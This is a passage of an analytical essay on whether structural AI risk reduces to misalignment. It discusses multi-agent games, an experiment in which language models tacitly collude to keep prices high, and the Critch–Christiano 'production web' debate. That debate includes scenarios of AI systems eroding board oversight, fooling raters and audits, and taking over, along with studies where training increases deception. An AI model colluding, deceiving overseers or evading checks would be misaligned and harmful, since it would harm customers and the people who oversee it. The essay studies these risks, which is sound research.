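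A second bound concerns conflicts of interest that cooperation can't remove. Each freight company would get its best payoff, 4, by racing alone, but they can't both race alone, and the best average they can reach is 3. Sourbut and colleagues show that this gap shrinks to zero as collective alignment approaches 1. But similar preferences don't guarantee a good result. They also construct games in which collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1 and the agents still lose almost everything in the only equilibrium.

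In some games, perfectly rational agents would give everyone their favourite outcome, but arbitrarily small lapses by each agent could lead to nearly the worst one. This gives some support to Critch's worry about rounding 0.9999 up to 1, although Sourbut and colleagues add that small lapses do much less harm in many other games.

The researchers also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, and varied one of the four measures while holding the other three at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. In these small games, alignment mattered more than capability. But they selected outcomes that matched the chosen scores and did not test real AI systems, so the experiment illustrates the theorems and is not evidence about how AI agents will behave.

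A defender of reduction can accept all of this and call the freight companies' problem a lack of capability. Sourbut and colleagues come close to this view when they remark in a footnote that agents with better cooperative abilities would not face a true prisoner's dilemma. I think that description is reasonable, but a defender who adopts it gives up the claim that the harm comes from misalignment. Engineers could perfectly align each agent without improving the agents' collective capability at all.

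### Costs that fall on other people

When a freight company switches from restraint to racing, it gains 1 and the other company loses 3, whatever the other does. That loss is an externality, a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit use this idea to distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals. Social alignment also takes into account the system's effects on everyone else, including externalities. They argue that direct alignment is mainly a matter of better engineering, while social alignment requires governance because it involves conflicts between what individuals want and what is good for the group.

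The freight delegates have perfect direct alignment and poor social alignment. Suppose instead that each delegate valued the other board's payoff at a fraction *w* of its own board's. Racing would raise its own board's payoff by 1 and lower the other's by 3, which the delegate would count as a loss of 3*w*, so it would choose restraint if *w* were above 1/3. Both boards would then get 3, which is more than they get when each delegate is loyal only to its own board.

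The boards might not choose such delegates. If B's delegate will show restraint regardless, A's board does better with a delegate that cares only about A, because that delegate will race and get A a payoff of 4. The boards therefore face the same dilemma when they choose their delegates. A regulator could require considerate delegates, or the boards could agree to use them and let each other check. Calling the original delegates "socially misaligned" uses the word in the broad sense that makes reduction true by definition.

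### Language models that keep prices high

An externality can also fall on people who have no delegate in the game, and then cooperation between the agents may cause the harm. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language models in charge of pricing for two competing firms. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each model saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own firm's sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The instructions made the firm's long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The models could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that the competitor was also a machine.

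Each unit cost 1 to produce. If the firms competed for a single round, the equilibrium price would be 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues first tested GPT-4 in 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions. When the instructions reminded the model that undercutting the competitor usually sells more of the product, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The version that told the model not to undermine profitability led to even higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers ran this second version again with GPT-5.2. Prices were again well above the competitive level, with an average of 1.79 and a median of 1.72.

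The models seem to have managed this through repeated play. When one firm cut its price, the other tended to cut its own in the next round, and the effect faded over several rounds. These reactions were stronger under the instructions that led to higher prices. To test whether fear of price wars played a part, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. The swap also erased the model's other notes, and the effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of price wars probably explains only part of the result.

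The models solved a prisoner's dilemma for the firms. Each firm could have gained for a while by undercutting the other, but both would have earned less if both had done so. Because neither did, customers paid higher prices. A delegation game between the two firms would leave out this loss because the customers are not principals, so collective capability could be perfect while people outside the game got steadily poorer.

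Whether the models were loyal depends on what the merchants wanted. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who has no intention of colluding and asks a chatbot whether it might do so. When they asked ChatGPT this, it said it would not help with collusion. If several merchants trust such an answer, their customers may still pay too much, "despite all merchants having acted in good faith". If a merchant wants to compete on price, a model that keeps prices high is misaligned with him. If he wants as much profit as he can get without an agreement with his competitors, the model has done what he asked. The experiment is strong evidence for third-party harm only in the second case, though I suspect most merchants are of that kind. Even then, the models served the merchants imperfectly, because a price above the monopoly level also reduces the firms' profits.

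These results do not carry over to every market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient language-model agents settled on prices about 22% above the one-round equilibrium. Three agents settled on prices 36% above it, although they took longer. The markup fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. Agents told to care little about the future priced competitively, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Fish and colleagues had found almost no change when they told GPT-4 only that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, so the effect may depend on the wording. Language models also failed to keep prices high against Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error.

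This fragility is good for customers, but it weakens the hope that repeated play will lead AI companies or states to restrain themselves. If five similar agents struggle to keep prices up without an agreement, five rivals may also struggle to keep their safety reviews, especially since a skipped review may be harder to see than a price cut.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work that found related behaviour in markets where firms choose quantities instead of prices. Language-model firms with a lasting memory divided up markets among themselves without communicating directly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) sets out to test three remedies. One works on the agent itself by giving it different instructions, while the other two change its situation by adding either expected damages that reduce the profit from high prices or another market participant.

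Großmann concludes more generally that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. He cites a study in which groups of agents built from models trained to follow ethical principles met business goals better than single agents, but scored worse on ethics. In another, agents with a shared goal began to pursue conflicting aims once they could talk privately. Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A defender of reduction could therefore blame small flaws in each agent that only became visible in a group. The prisoner's dilemma supports his conclusion better, because we can stipulate that its agents have no flaws. The experiments are better evidence that real AI systems produce group effects their users did not ask for.

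### From inefficiency to catastrophe

All this shows that loyal agents can produce results that are bad for their principals or for others, but not that those results would be catastrophic. In the freight example, each board's payoff of 1 could stand for anything from slightly lower profits to ruin. Even the theorem about losing nearly everything compares the result only with the best and worst outcomes in the game, and the worst might be merely annoying.

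The prisoner's dilemma is also harder to apply to catastrophes than it looks. If mutual racing would destroy both companies, each 1 in the table might become −100. Racing is then no longer always the best choice. A delegate that expects the other company to race will restrain itself, because being left behind with 0 is far better than −100. The situation is still dangerous, since each side wants the other to back down and both may hold out for too long.

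The dilemma returns under at least two conditions. The first is that falling behind is even worse than mutual racing, as a government might believe if it expects the winner to conquer its country. The second is that the damage is spread over many parties. Suppose each of a thousand companies gains 1 by racing but does 0.01 of damage to every company, including itself. Each is better off by 0.99 if it races, whatever the others do, but if they all race, each gains 1 and suffers 10 of damage. As with greenhouse gas emissions, no single company's decision makes much difference to the outcome, and a perfectly loyal delegate would keep recommending that its company race.

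Großmann considers the objection that alignment research is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every harmful side effect. He answers that nobody can reliably predict which harms will stay small, because small changes in a complex society can interact and cross thresholds. That is a good reason to watch for such effects, but it does not show how high prices or skipped reviews could lead to the loss of human control.

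Greenblatt asked for such a path in the 2025 discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He granted that, even with technical misalignment solved, there could in principle be an equilibrium in which everyone seeks power without coordinating, the side effects leave everyone with almost nothing, and something non-human ends up in control. But he didn't see a plausible case for this, in the paper or elsewhere. He expected shareholders' and board members' selfish efforts to keep their power to be enough for some humans to stay in charge. He argued that corruption, failed coordination and similar problems waste resources but mostly move power between people. The examples in this section don't meet that challenge, because the freight boards lose money to each other or to waste, and the customers' money goes to the owners of the two firms.

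## How competition reduces human oversight

Critch proposed a path from competition to the loss of human control four years before Greenblatt asked for one. The longest story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "production web", a group of automated companies that ends up needing nothing from people. Kosoy and Christiano objected to the story in the comments, and Critch changed it in reply, in ways that matter for the dispute.

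### The production web

The story begins when several technology companies sell software that studies a firm's finances, messages and working relationships to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their teams, including settling disputes between colleagues. Firms begin to replace managers, and in some cases chief executives, with the software, and those that hesitate lose ground to their competitors.

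The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and manufacturers with robots join in, until the group can meet all its own needs. One member then develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years machines do almost all the work, and the employees have left with generous retirement packages.

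So far most people are better off, because goods have become plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the web, which switches to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they relied on. Courts can't easily step in, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' sites are too well defended to shut down. The companies use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until everyone dies.

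Critch then retells the story in two versions with some of the roles changed, and both end in human extinction. In one, the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the other, the banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each company's spending benefits society. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, and their economies boom. The stricter countries either follow or become unimportant. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

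Critch calls the automation of the economy a robust, agent-agnostic process because he thinks a feedback loop keeps it on course. Any slow step in production, such as a human manager, a bank or a strict regulator, costs money to whoever keeps it, and business moves to competitors that have removed it. One firm's decision to keep its human managers changes which firms grow, but the economy still becomes more automated. Critch doesn't think all such processes are harmful. He supports a proposal for regulators to compete in finding solutions to AI risks, which he regards as a robust process that would protect people.

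He also tells a much faster version. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its new digital currency, and developers use it to build organisations that make deals without human managers. By day 150 these organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. They build free houses and give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise campaign for regulation. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and divide the planet among themselves to avoid a fight.

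All four versions assume that firms nearly always make the most efficient change available, and make it soon. One reader of the post doubted this, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. Those factors would weaken the feedback loop but not remove it. A bank might survive for decades if it costs its clients a tenth of a percent of their income, but it won't if it makes them miss most of their deals.

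### Where would a loyal firm go wrong?

Kosoy objected that the management software and trading programs in these stories do not serve their owners or users, so they are misaligned in the ordinary sense. She did see ways in which many AI systems could be harder to handle than one. Loyal systems with different owners might settle into an outcome that all the owners dislike, and aligned AI might have to compete with unaligned AI that is already in use. But she did not find either problem in what Critch had written.

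Critch had described each company as roughly trying to maximise production, and Christiano asked why a company would have that goal if it were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate, trade with the web and produce as efficiently as it could, and he couldn't see when it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition may explain why firms produce and reinvest so much, but it does not determine who receives the proceeds.

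He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board what was going wrong. If the system wanted what its shareholders wanted, the coming disaster would be as bad by its standards as by theirs, and it would have every reason to seek the board's help. And if food and oxygen were running short, one would expect it to work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

Competition could stop firms from looking after people if rivals that reinvest everything overtake those that don't, but Christiano thought this effect was far too slow. He estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99% of their income and you reinvested 95%, spending the rest on things you value, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. On the simplest assumption, that the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, your share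 would fall only to 10,000<sup>−0.04/0.99</sup>, or about 69%, of its original size. Christiano added that taxes usually move much more than this from savers to spenders, and that war redistributes property faster than differences in saving do. He expected that if competition ruined humanity, it would be through war or a scramble for unclaimed resources in space, and people or their AI systems could try to negotiate treaties about both.

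Another reader disputed Christiano's premise that today's firms try to benefit their shareholders, arguing that firms instead try to raise the value of their shares. A company may make its shareholders richer while poisoning the place where they live, and someone who owns shares in two rivals may lose money when one destroys the other. The correction is fair, but a firm that pursues its share price at its shareholders' expense is already failing its principals, so these examples support reducing structural risk to principal-agent failure more than they support Critch.

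### The board that cancels its meetings

Critch replied by describing how a company's oversight disappears. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, in what Critch calls "alignment check-ins", and the directors' comments keep its decisions closer to what they want. But the directors come to see the meetings as slow, bureaucratic and the reason the company is losing business, so they increasingly tell the system to act without meeting them first. Even if it warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, they tell it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". This is also Critch's answer to why the chief executive doesn't talk to the board when there is something terrible to discuss, since by then the directors have given up most of the meetings where they could have discussed it.

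Every board makes this choice and wishes the others would stop. Neither the directors nor their AI systems reach an agreement, which Critch calls a failure of bargaining. He notes that antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, may stand in the way. The companies agree on simple aims such as higher production, but not on complicated ones such as protecting human values. The AI systems therefore become less and less aligned with people, which each board approves of in its own company but regrets in the others.

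Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so it matters little to him whether such a system is called misaligned. In his example, an AI chief executive keeps the board satisfied with each decision, given what the company's competitors are doing. He considers this a high but imperfect level of alignment.

Christiano regarded it as a central example of misalignment. He wrote that if researchers made no progress on alignment at all, we would get systems that keep you happy from day to day while drifting away from what you really want. In his view, a system that behaves well only when you can check, and understands that its other actions will lead to your death, is not trying to do what you want. He agreed that an aligned system will not necessarily succeed at bargaining, but he thought the systems in the story could do better without a bargain, by using their companies' wealth for the shareholders.

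Kosoy and Christiano were right about the stories as Critch first wrote them. The companies' "true objectives" are opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned to produce good business results. This is close to a standard description of how misalignment arises. In the fast version, the automated organisations send armed drones to visit heads of state and run news sites that hide who operates them. Their owners probably did not want any of this.

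The revised story is stronger, because a loyal system would obey a board that told it to stop asking for approval. The directors lose oversight without any deception, and each board may be acting reasonably given what the others do. The freight companies faced the same dilemma. But Critch still has to explain why unsupervised companies would use up the oxygen. After years without a meeting, a loyal system might misjudge its directors' wishes on many subjects, but it would still know that they want to breathe. It could fail them if keeping people alive cost enough to bankrupt any company that tried. Otherwise the most likely explanation is Christiano's, that the system never cared about the directors and the meetings had been restraining it.

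Critch showed that competition can remove oversight from loyal systems, and Christiano showed that removing oversight is not enough for extinction. One reader suggested they might be imagining different kinds of check-in. If a few people can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and commercial pressure is leading the board to give up a check-in that takes little effort. If correcting the system takes a large fraction of the effort used to train it, it was badly misaligned all along. The reader guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow to be competitive.

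### Can people who value less win?

The two then argued about whether caring for people puts a company or country at a serious disadvantage. Critch agreed that supporting humanity would be only a very small disadvantage in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He described two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency forms within one of them. It makes its culture slightly more productive, but never enough to alarm the leaders on either side into negotiating. Eventually the rival culture feels threatened and lets a similar group grow within itself. The two groups have much in common, cooperate well, and together push out the cultures that produced them.

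Christiano asked why the efficiency-minded group should pull ahead, since people who want humanity to flourish can also invest their money to have more influence later. He also doubted that the two groups would cooperate so well. An American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to Chinese manufacturers would lose business, and market selection would work against it. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. The firms would be cooperating, but their owners would gain too, so this example doesn't explain how the owners end up with nothing.

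Critch said that the groups' members are misaligned with the survival of humanity, while their technology is aligned with the members. If so, the fault lies partly in what some people want. A defender of reduction could call that misuse or recklessness, although nobody in the story needs to intend a catastrophe.

Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, wrote that the production web story would no longer be very believable if either the AI systems were properly aligned or people coordinated much better, and Critch agreed. This puts the production web in the column of the earlier table where both causes are needed, which is not enough to reduce it to misalignment.

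Critch and Christiano still disagreed about what to do. Critch wanted more of the researchers who worried about extinction to study bargaining and cooperation, because he expected large technology companies to work on alignment anyway. Christiano replied that the companies in the story do try to control their systems, and fail. Customers and boards may be satisfied with a system that only appears to do a good job, so commercial incentives might not produce enough alignment. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought competition was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned AI so much freedom, but he expected reasonably good alignment between each system and its principal to remove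 most of the danger.

### Christiano's version of the story

Shortly afterwards Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, AI systems run factories, design machines and invest money, and economic growth speeds up until people can no longer judge most of the work for themselves. Developers train the systems to produce results that people will rate highly. Sometimes a result that looked good turns out to be bad, as when an AI system invests in a scheme that it recognises as fraudulent but its owner does not.

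People respond to this problem by adding sensors, audits and AI systems that check other AI systems, and for a while these work. Each improvement makes the human raters harder to fool, but the systems still don't aim for good results in the world. As machines do more of the work, humans do a smaller share of the checking, and eventually the systems can make every instrument look fine while people lose control of the world.

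Competition matters here too, because a country or firm that stopped using such systems would fall behind. But Christiano's title includes the word "alignment", and his explanation centres on systems that optimise for high ratings rather than good results. He deliberately imagined a world in which alignment was harder, and society handled AI more competently, than he expected. One reader of the exchange thought his story differed from the production web mostly in wording.

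Stronger institutions would help much more in Critch's revised story than in Christiano's. In Critch's, the boards could have kept control by continuing to meet if they had found a way to stop racing. In Christiano's, people keep checking the systems, but the checks fail. Anyone who hopes that regulators can make up for imperfect alignment therefore has to assume that the systems will stay easy enough to check.

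### One-time and perpetual costs

Much of this argument depends on the size of the alignment tax, which is what developers give up to keep AI aligned. markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment makes a system useless, people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. *The case for a negative alignment tax* speculates that alignment might make a system more capable. Competition would then favour aligned AI, and the pressure in the production web would benefit humanity.

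The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with it. People can find ways to bear the tax, for example by agreeing that everyone will bear it together, or they can reduce it through better technical methods. Critch's boards would have to bear the tax to keep their meetings. Christiano thought reducing the tax was the easier way to make progress.

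In the 2025 discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of Greenblatt's opponents proposed a simple model of how keeping people in charge could make a group lose to its competitors. Two groups, each made up of people and AI, compete for power, and at first people are in charge of both. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B gives the same instruction, but also tells its AI to make sure the group's people stay in charge. Only the more powerful group survives the week. The opponent predicted that group A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

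Greenblatt questioned the rule that only one group survives. He also changed group B's goal to maximizing the resources its people control on average, without requiring certainty. If alignment is solved, B's AI can then compete exactly as A's does while letting people decide how to use the proceeds. It must spend a little to keep them alive, but Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone now costs only about 1% of world output. The two groups would therefore have almost equal chances.

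Greenblatt then considered what happens if alignment is not solved. Suppose that B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and that the leader takes everything. B spends one month on alignment research, which has a 50% chance of success. It still wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, compared with 1/2 if alignment took no time and was certain to succeed. Greenblatt accepted that this would be a serious loss, but he attributed it to B's failure to align its AI and A's indifference about keeping control. He thought the underlying disagreement was about whether the tax is perpetual or one-time.

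Suppose that the winner-takes-all rule doesn't apply, that both groups start with half of all resources, and that A's resources double every year. If B pauses for three months and then grows as fast as A, A grows by a factor of 2<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 1.19, during the pause, so B's share drops to 1/(1 + 1.19), or about 46%, and stays there. If B never pauses but its resources grow by a factor of only 1.9 a year, its size relative to A falls by 5% each year.

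| Years | B's share after a three-month pause | B's share if it grows by 1.9 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 49% |
| 10 | 46% | 37% |
| 50 | 46% | 7% |
| 100 | 46% | 0.6% |

The permanent tax reduces B's share less for about the first three years, but almost wipes it out in the end. A head start would only postpone this. Kosoy suspected in 2021 that alignment must carry some tax, and that aligned AI would therefore need a significant lead over unaligned AI. At these growth rates, a one-year lead disappears after about thirteen and a half years. But a tax that shrinks quickly enough has an effect like that of a pause. If the gap in growth halves every year, B ends up with a share of about 47%.

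Group B's people could still live very well on 7% of the total, because after fifty years at 1.9 the group would be many trillions of times richer than when it started. They would be in danger if A could take their property by force, or if both groups needed something that cannot grow, such as land. Even a brief pause can also ruin B's chances if the leader takes everything. In Greenblatt's version, with leads of at most three months, a three-month pause leaves B with no chance of winning, although B loses only 4 percentage points when both groups can survive.

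The tax could be one-time or perpetual. Greenblatt's opponent argued that checking would remain expensive even if alignment were easy. An honest AI system might tell its owners that it can build a successor that will win the race and has a 90% chance of being aligned, and they might accept. If they take the same gamble with every new generation, the chance that all the systems are still aligned falls to about 35% after ten generations and 12% after twenty. A more careful group would have to test every successor thoroughly, and would lose ground each time to groups that didn't. Greenblatt answered that AI systems might eventually try to keep themselves and their successors aligned. The tax should shrink if they can also do the testing cheaply and at machine speed, but it will probably last as long as the race if people have to do it.

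Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person and five AI workers, each able to do a person's job, while the other employs ten AI workers and no people. An investor would choose the second. Greenblatt did not deny that people might lose their jobs this way, but he thought some of them could still own and control the companies. This is plausible for shareholders who do no work, because they don't slow production down, but directors who read contracts do. Competition can therefore leave people with legal ownership while removing those who check what the AI workers are doing. The owners are then safe only if the AI workers are loyal to them.

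### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also affect what AI systems learn to do. Batu El and James Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with small open language models. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for politicians, or social media posts about news stories. Other language models played the customers, voters and readers, and chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning versions and, in a second method, also on the audience's reasons for its choices.

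The models became better at winning, but they also behaved worse. The table gives El and Zou's headline results.

| Setting | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

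The side effects appeared even though the instructions told the models to be truthful. The reported increases are relative, so even after nearly tripling, disinformation could still appear in only a minority of social media posts. The audiences were also simulated, whereas real customers can return a product, warn their friends or sue, which would make some kinds of deception less profitable than in the simulation.

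El and Zou call the result misalignment. As with the models that kept prices high, whether that is right depends on what the merchant wanted. If he wanted honest advertising, commercial pressure helped cause misalignment. If he cared only about sales, he told the model to be truthful without meaning it, and he may be guilty of misuse or negligence. Populist rhetoric is even harder to classify, since some candidates would ask for it.

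It is also unclear how much of the effect came from competition. The models learned from what their audience preferred, and a monopolist who trained a model to maximize sales might also have taught it to lie. Researchers could test this by training some models against rivals and others only to raise a single seller's sales, then comparing how often they deceive. In a market, though, competition gives sellers a reason to use this kind of training even if they dislike its effects. The experiment therefore fits best with the view that structure can cause misalignment, and offers little support for the stronger claim that competition would do the same harm with AI that stayed loyal to honest owners.

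It also roughly estimates one alignment tax. A seller who refused to train a model in this way would forgo a sales gain of about 6.3%, or less if honest training could achieve part of that gain. Many firms could bear that loss if it stayed the same size. It would become a perpetual tax, the more dangerous kind, if rivals reinvested the extra income and grew faster every year.

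## How people could lose influence over economy, culture and state

The production web became dangerous when its companies no longer needed anything from people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Duvenaud and their co-authors, applies a similar idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without people. AI could change that even if every AI system followed its instructions and none sought power.

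### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or take their business elsewhere. They also influence institutions just by being needed. An employer has to pay enough for its workers to live on, and a government that wants tax revenue and a capable army has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. The paper argues that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI did the work, people would lose this influence, and their deliberate influence would shrink too, because a strike achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers.

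In the paper, an institution is "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, so a "misaligned economy" need not contain a single AI system that disobeys its owner. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the world's resources and decisions. In the more severe case, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

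History offers some support for the idea that being needed protects people. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. But being needed can't be people's only protection. Another commenter pointed out that rich heirs often live well without contributing labour or thought, and many pensioners do too. The law protects them, but so far people have been needed to write and enforce it. Much of the disagreement between Davidson and *Gradual Disempowerment* is about whether the law would still protect the idle if everyone were idle.

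### The economy: who gets the income?

Most people earn their money from wages, and their spending influences what the economy produces. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for more than a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will take over that work as well. Firms and students would also stop investing in skills that AI was about to make obsolete, which would speed up the change. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so high wages would not show that the danger was far off.

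Davidson objects that the income still has to go to someone. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, and AI then takes over all the work. If AI systems earn no wages, all 100 go to the people who own the companies, machines and land. If AI systems earn 60 but must spend it all renting computers that people own, people still get all 100. Even if AI systems keep their wages, a 50% tax on those wages would return 30 to people, giving them 70 in total.

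This leaves open which people get the money. A household with large investments would do very well, while one that had lived on wages would get nothing unless the state taxed the owners. Davidson accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated, but he expects it to stay with humans. He also doubts that competition would lead AI systems to own property. An owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible without any oversight and still receive the money.

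The case in which AI systems spend everything they earn depends on their wages falling to the cost of running them. Davidson expects this because people can quickly build more computers and run more copies. A commenter replied that by the same reasoning no company could grow, since competition would push its revenue down to its expenses. Some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage, and some AI systems might do so too. Davidson agreed that wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, though he thought they might come close.

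Kulveit's main reply was that ownership depends on the state to enforce property rights, though people in Britain or America tend to see those rights as very stable. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now. Another participant, answering for Kulveit, said that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments or state payments, a single confiscation could ruin people who had no way to recover.

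People may also struggle to keep their share of an economy that is changing very fast. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, who held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson answered that people could have AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money, and that this would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned. The participant who had answered for Kulveit pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Another commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and that they would favour the few humans with access, which again leads to concentrated human power.

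People may also own something on paper without controlling it. Kulveit's example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from customs organisations going back to about the 13th century. At first the king had a lot of say in what they collected and could spend the money himself. The authority still collects in the monarch's name, but the monarch now has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. An AI-run fund could similarly collect income in the name of its human beneficiaries, who might have very little say in how the fund used it.

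Davidson suggested a way to make people less dependent on yearly payments from the state. The state could give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. That would protect people from a government that stopped redistributing, but not from one that took the investments.

On the economy alone, Davidson seems to have the stronger argument. The disappearance of wages doesn't by itself move wealth from people to machines, and most of the replies explain how some people could lose out to other people. The replies do establish that people would rely more heavily on the state, so much depends on whether the state would still protect them.

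Absolute disempowerment would require more, such as AI-run firms bidding up the price of the land and energy that people need for food and housing. A household whose income had grown tenfold could still afford only half as much food if food prices rose twentyfold. Davidson asked for concrete examples of strong incentives to do such harm and an estimate of their strength. The paper describes the mechanism but does not estimate its strength.

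### Culture: who decides what people want?

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats culture as something that evolves. Ideas, habits and stories compete for people's attention, and those that people pass on survive. Some spread because they are useful, others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, the harm they could do has been limited, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would run out of people to spread it. If AI systems could write, recommend and discuss culture among themselves, an ideology could survive without human followers. AI could also produce and test new variants much faster than people could learn to resist them.

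The paper gives an early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online and journalists wrote about it, and this material became training data for later models. Users could then bring out similar behaviour in unrelated models with a few lines of text. The pattern spread partly because models could easily reproduce it. But it did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it, so this is also an example of people noticing a problem and correcting it.

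Davidson agrees that culture could become more dangerous once human work no longer matters, and considers this one of the paper's best points. But he expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have much more money than AI, because producers will make what people pay for. He also expects that people exploited by AI content will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who choose content that helps them live well.

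Kulveit answered that this reasoning takes people's wants as given, but culture largely creates them. If AI systems produced most of culture, they would influence what buyers wanted. He claimed that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson replied that bad ideas had generally reduced Musk's influence, and that people would own the AI systems that produced culture. The participant answering for Kulveit then asked why people already produce clickbait. The owners of a media company may care only about profit, and competition would push them to make its content as hard to resist as possible.

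This exchange also bears on the claim that structural risk reduces to misalignment, because a media company's AI system can do exactly what the company wants while making millions of viewers worse off. Like the customers who paid too much when two language models kept prices high, the viewers are not the AI system's principals, and the company was never their agent. The harm can therefore occur without a misaligned AI system or, strictly speaking, a principal-agent failure.

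It is less clear that such harm would end with all humans losing power. For that to happen, the owners of media companies would have to be influenced by their own products or their rivals'. One of the paper's authors thought this was the main danger, and worried less about missing welfare payments than about the spread of the idea that people should hand AI as much power as possible, as fast as they can. An owner who came to believe this could give away control without any AI system disobeying.

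Another commenter doubted that quantity alone would win the argument. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he attacked people like them, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI would make witty content easy to produce. Suppose groups that favour human control fund 1% of the AI systems producing content, and groups that favour AI control fund 99%. The 1% might still be enough to make content that is about as entertaining, and if people prefer the message that they should stay in charge, that message would win. This is a reasonable guess if audiences can choose freely, but free choice would not protect people whose preferences AI had already changed.

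Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad in itself, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might govern better while giving them what they want. A society could hand over most decisions and keep the power to take them back. The worry about losing influence applies more clearly to a society that can no longer take them back, or can no longer imagine wanting to.

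### The state: do leaders stay in charge?

States have long needed their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out official orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on historians and political scientists who argue that this need helped create public education and wider political rights. Its best evidence is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by oil or similar income. Because such a state needs little tax from its citizens, they tend to be less involved in politics. It can also use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might resemble a rentier state.

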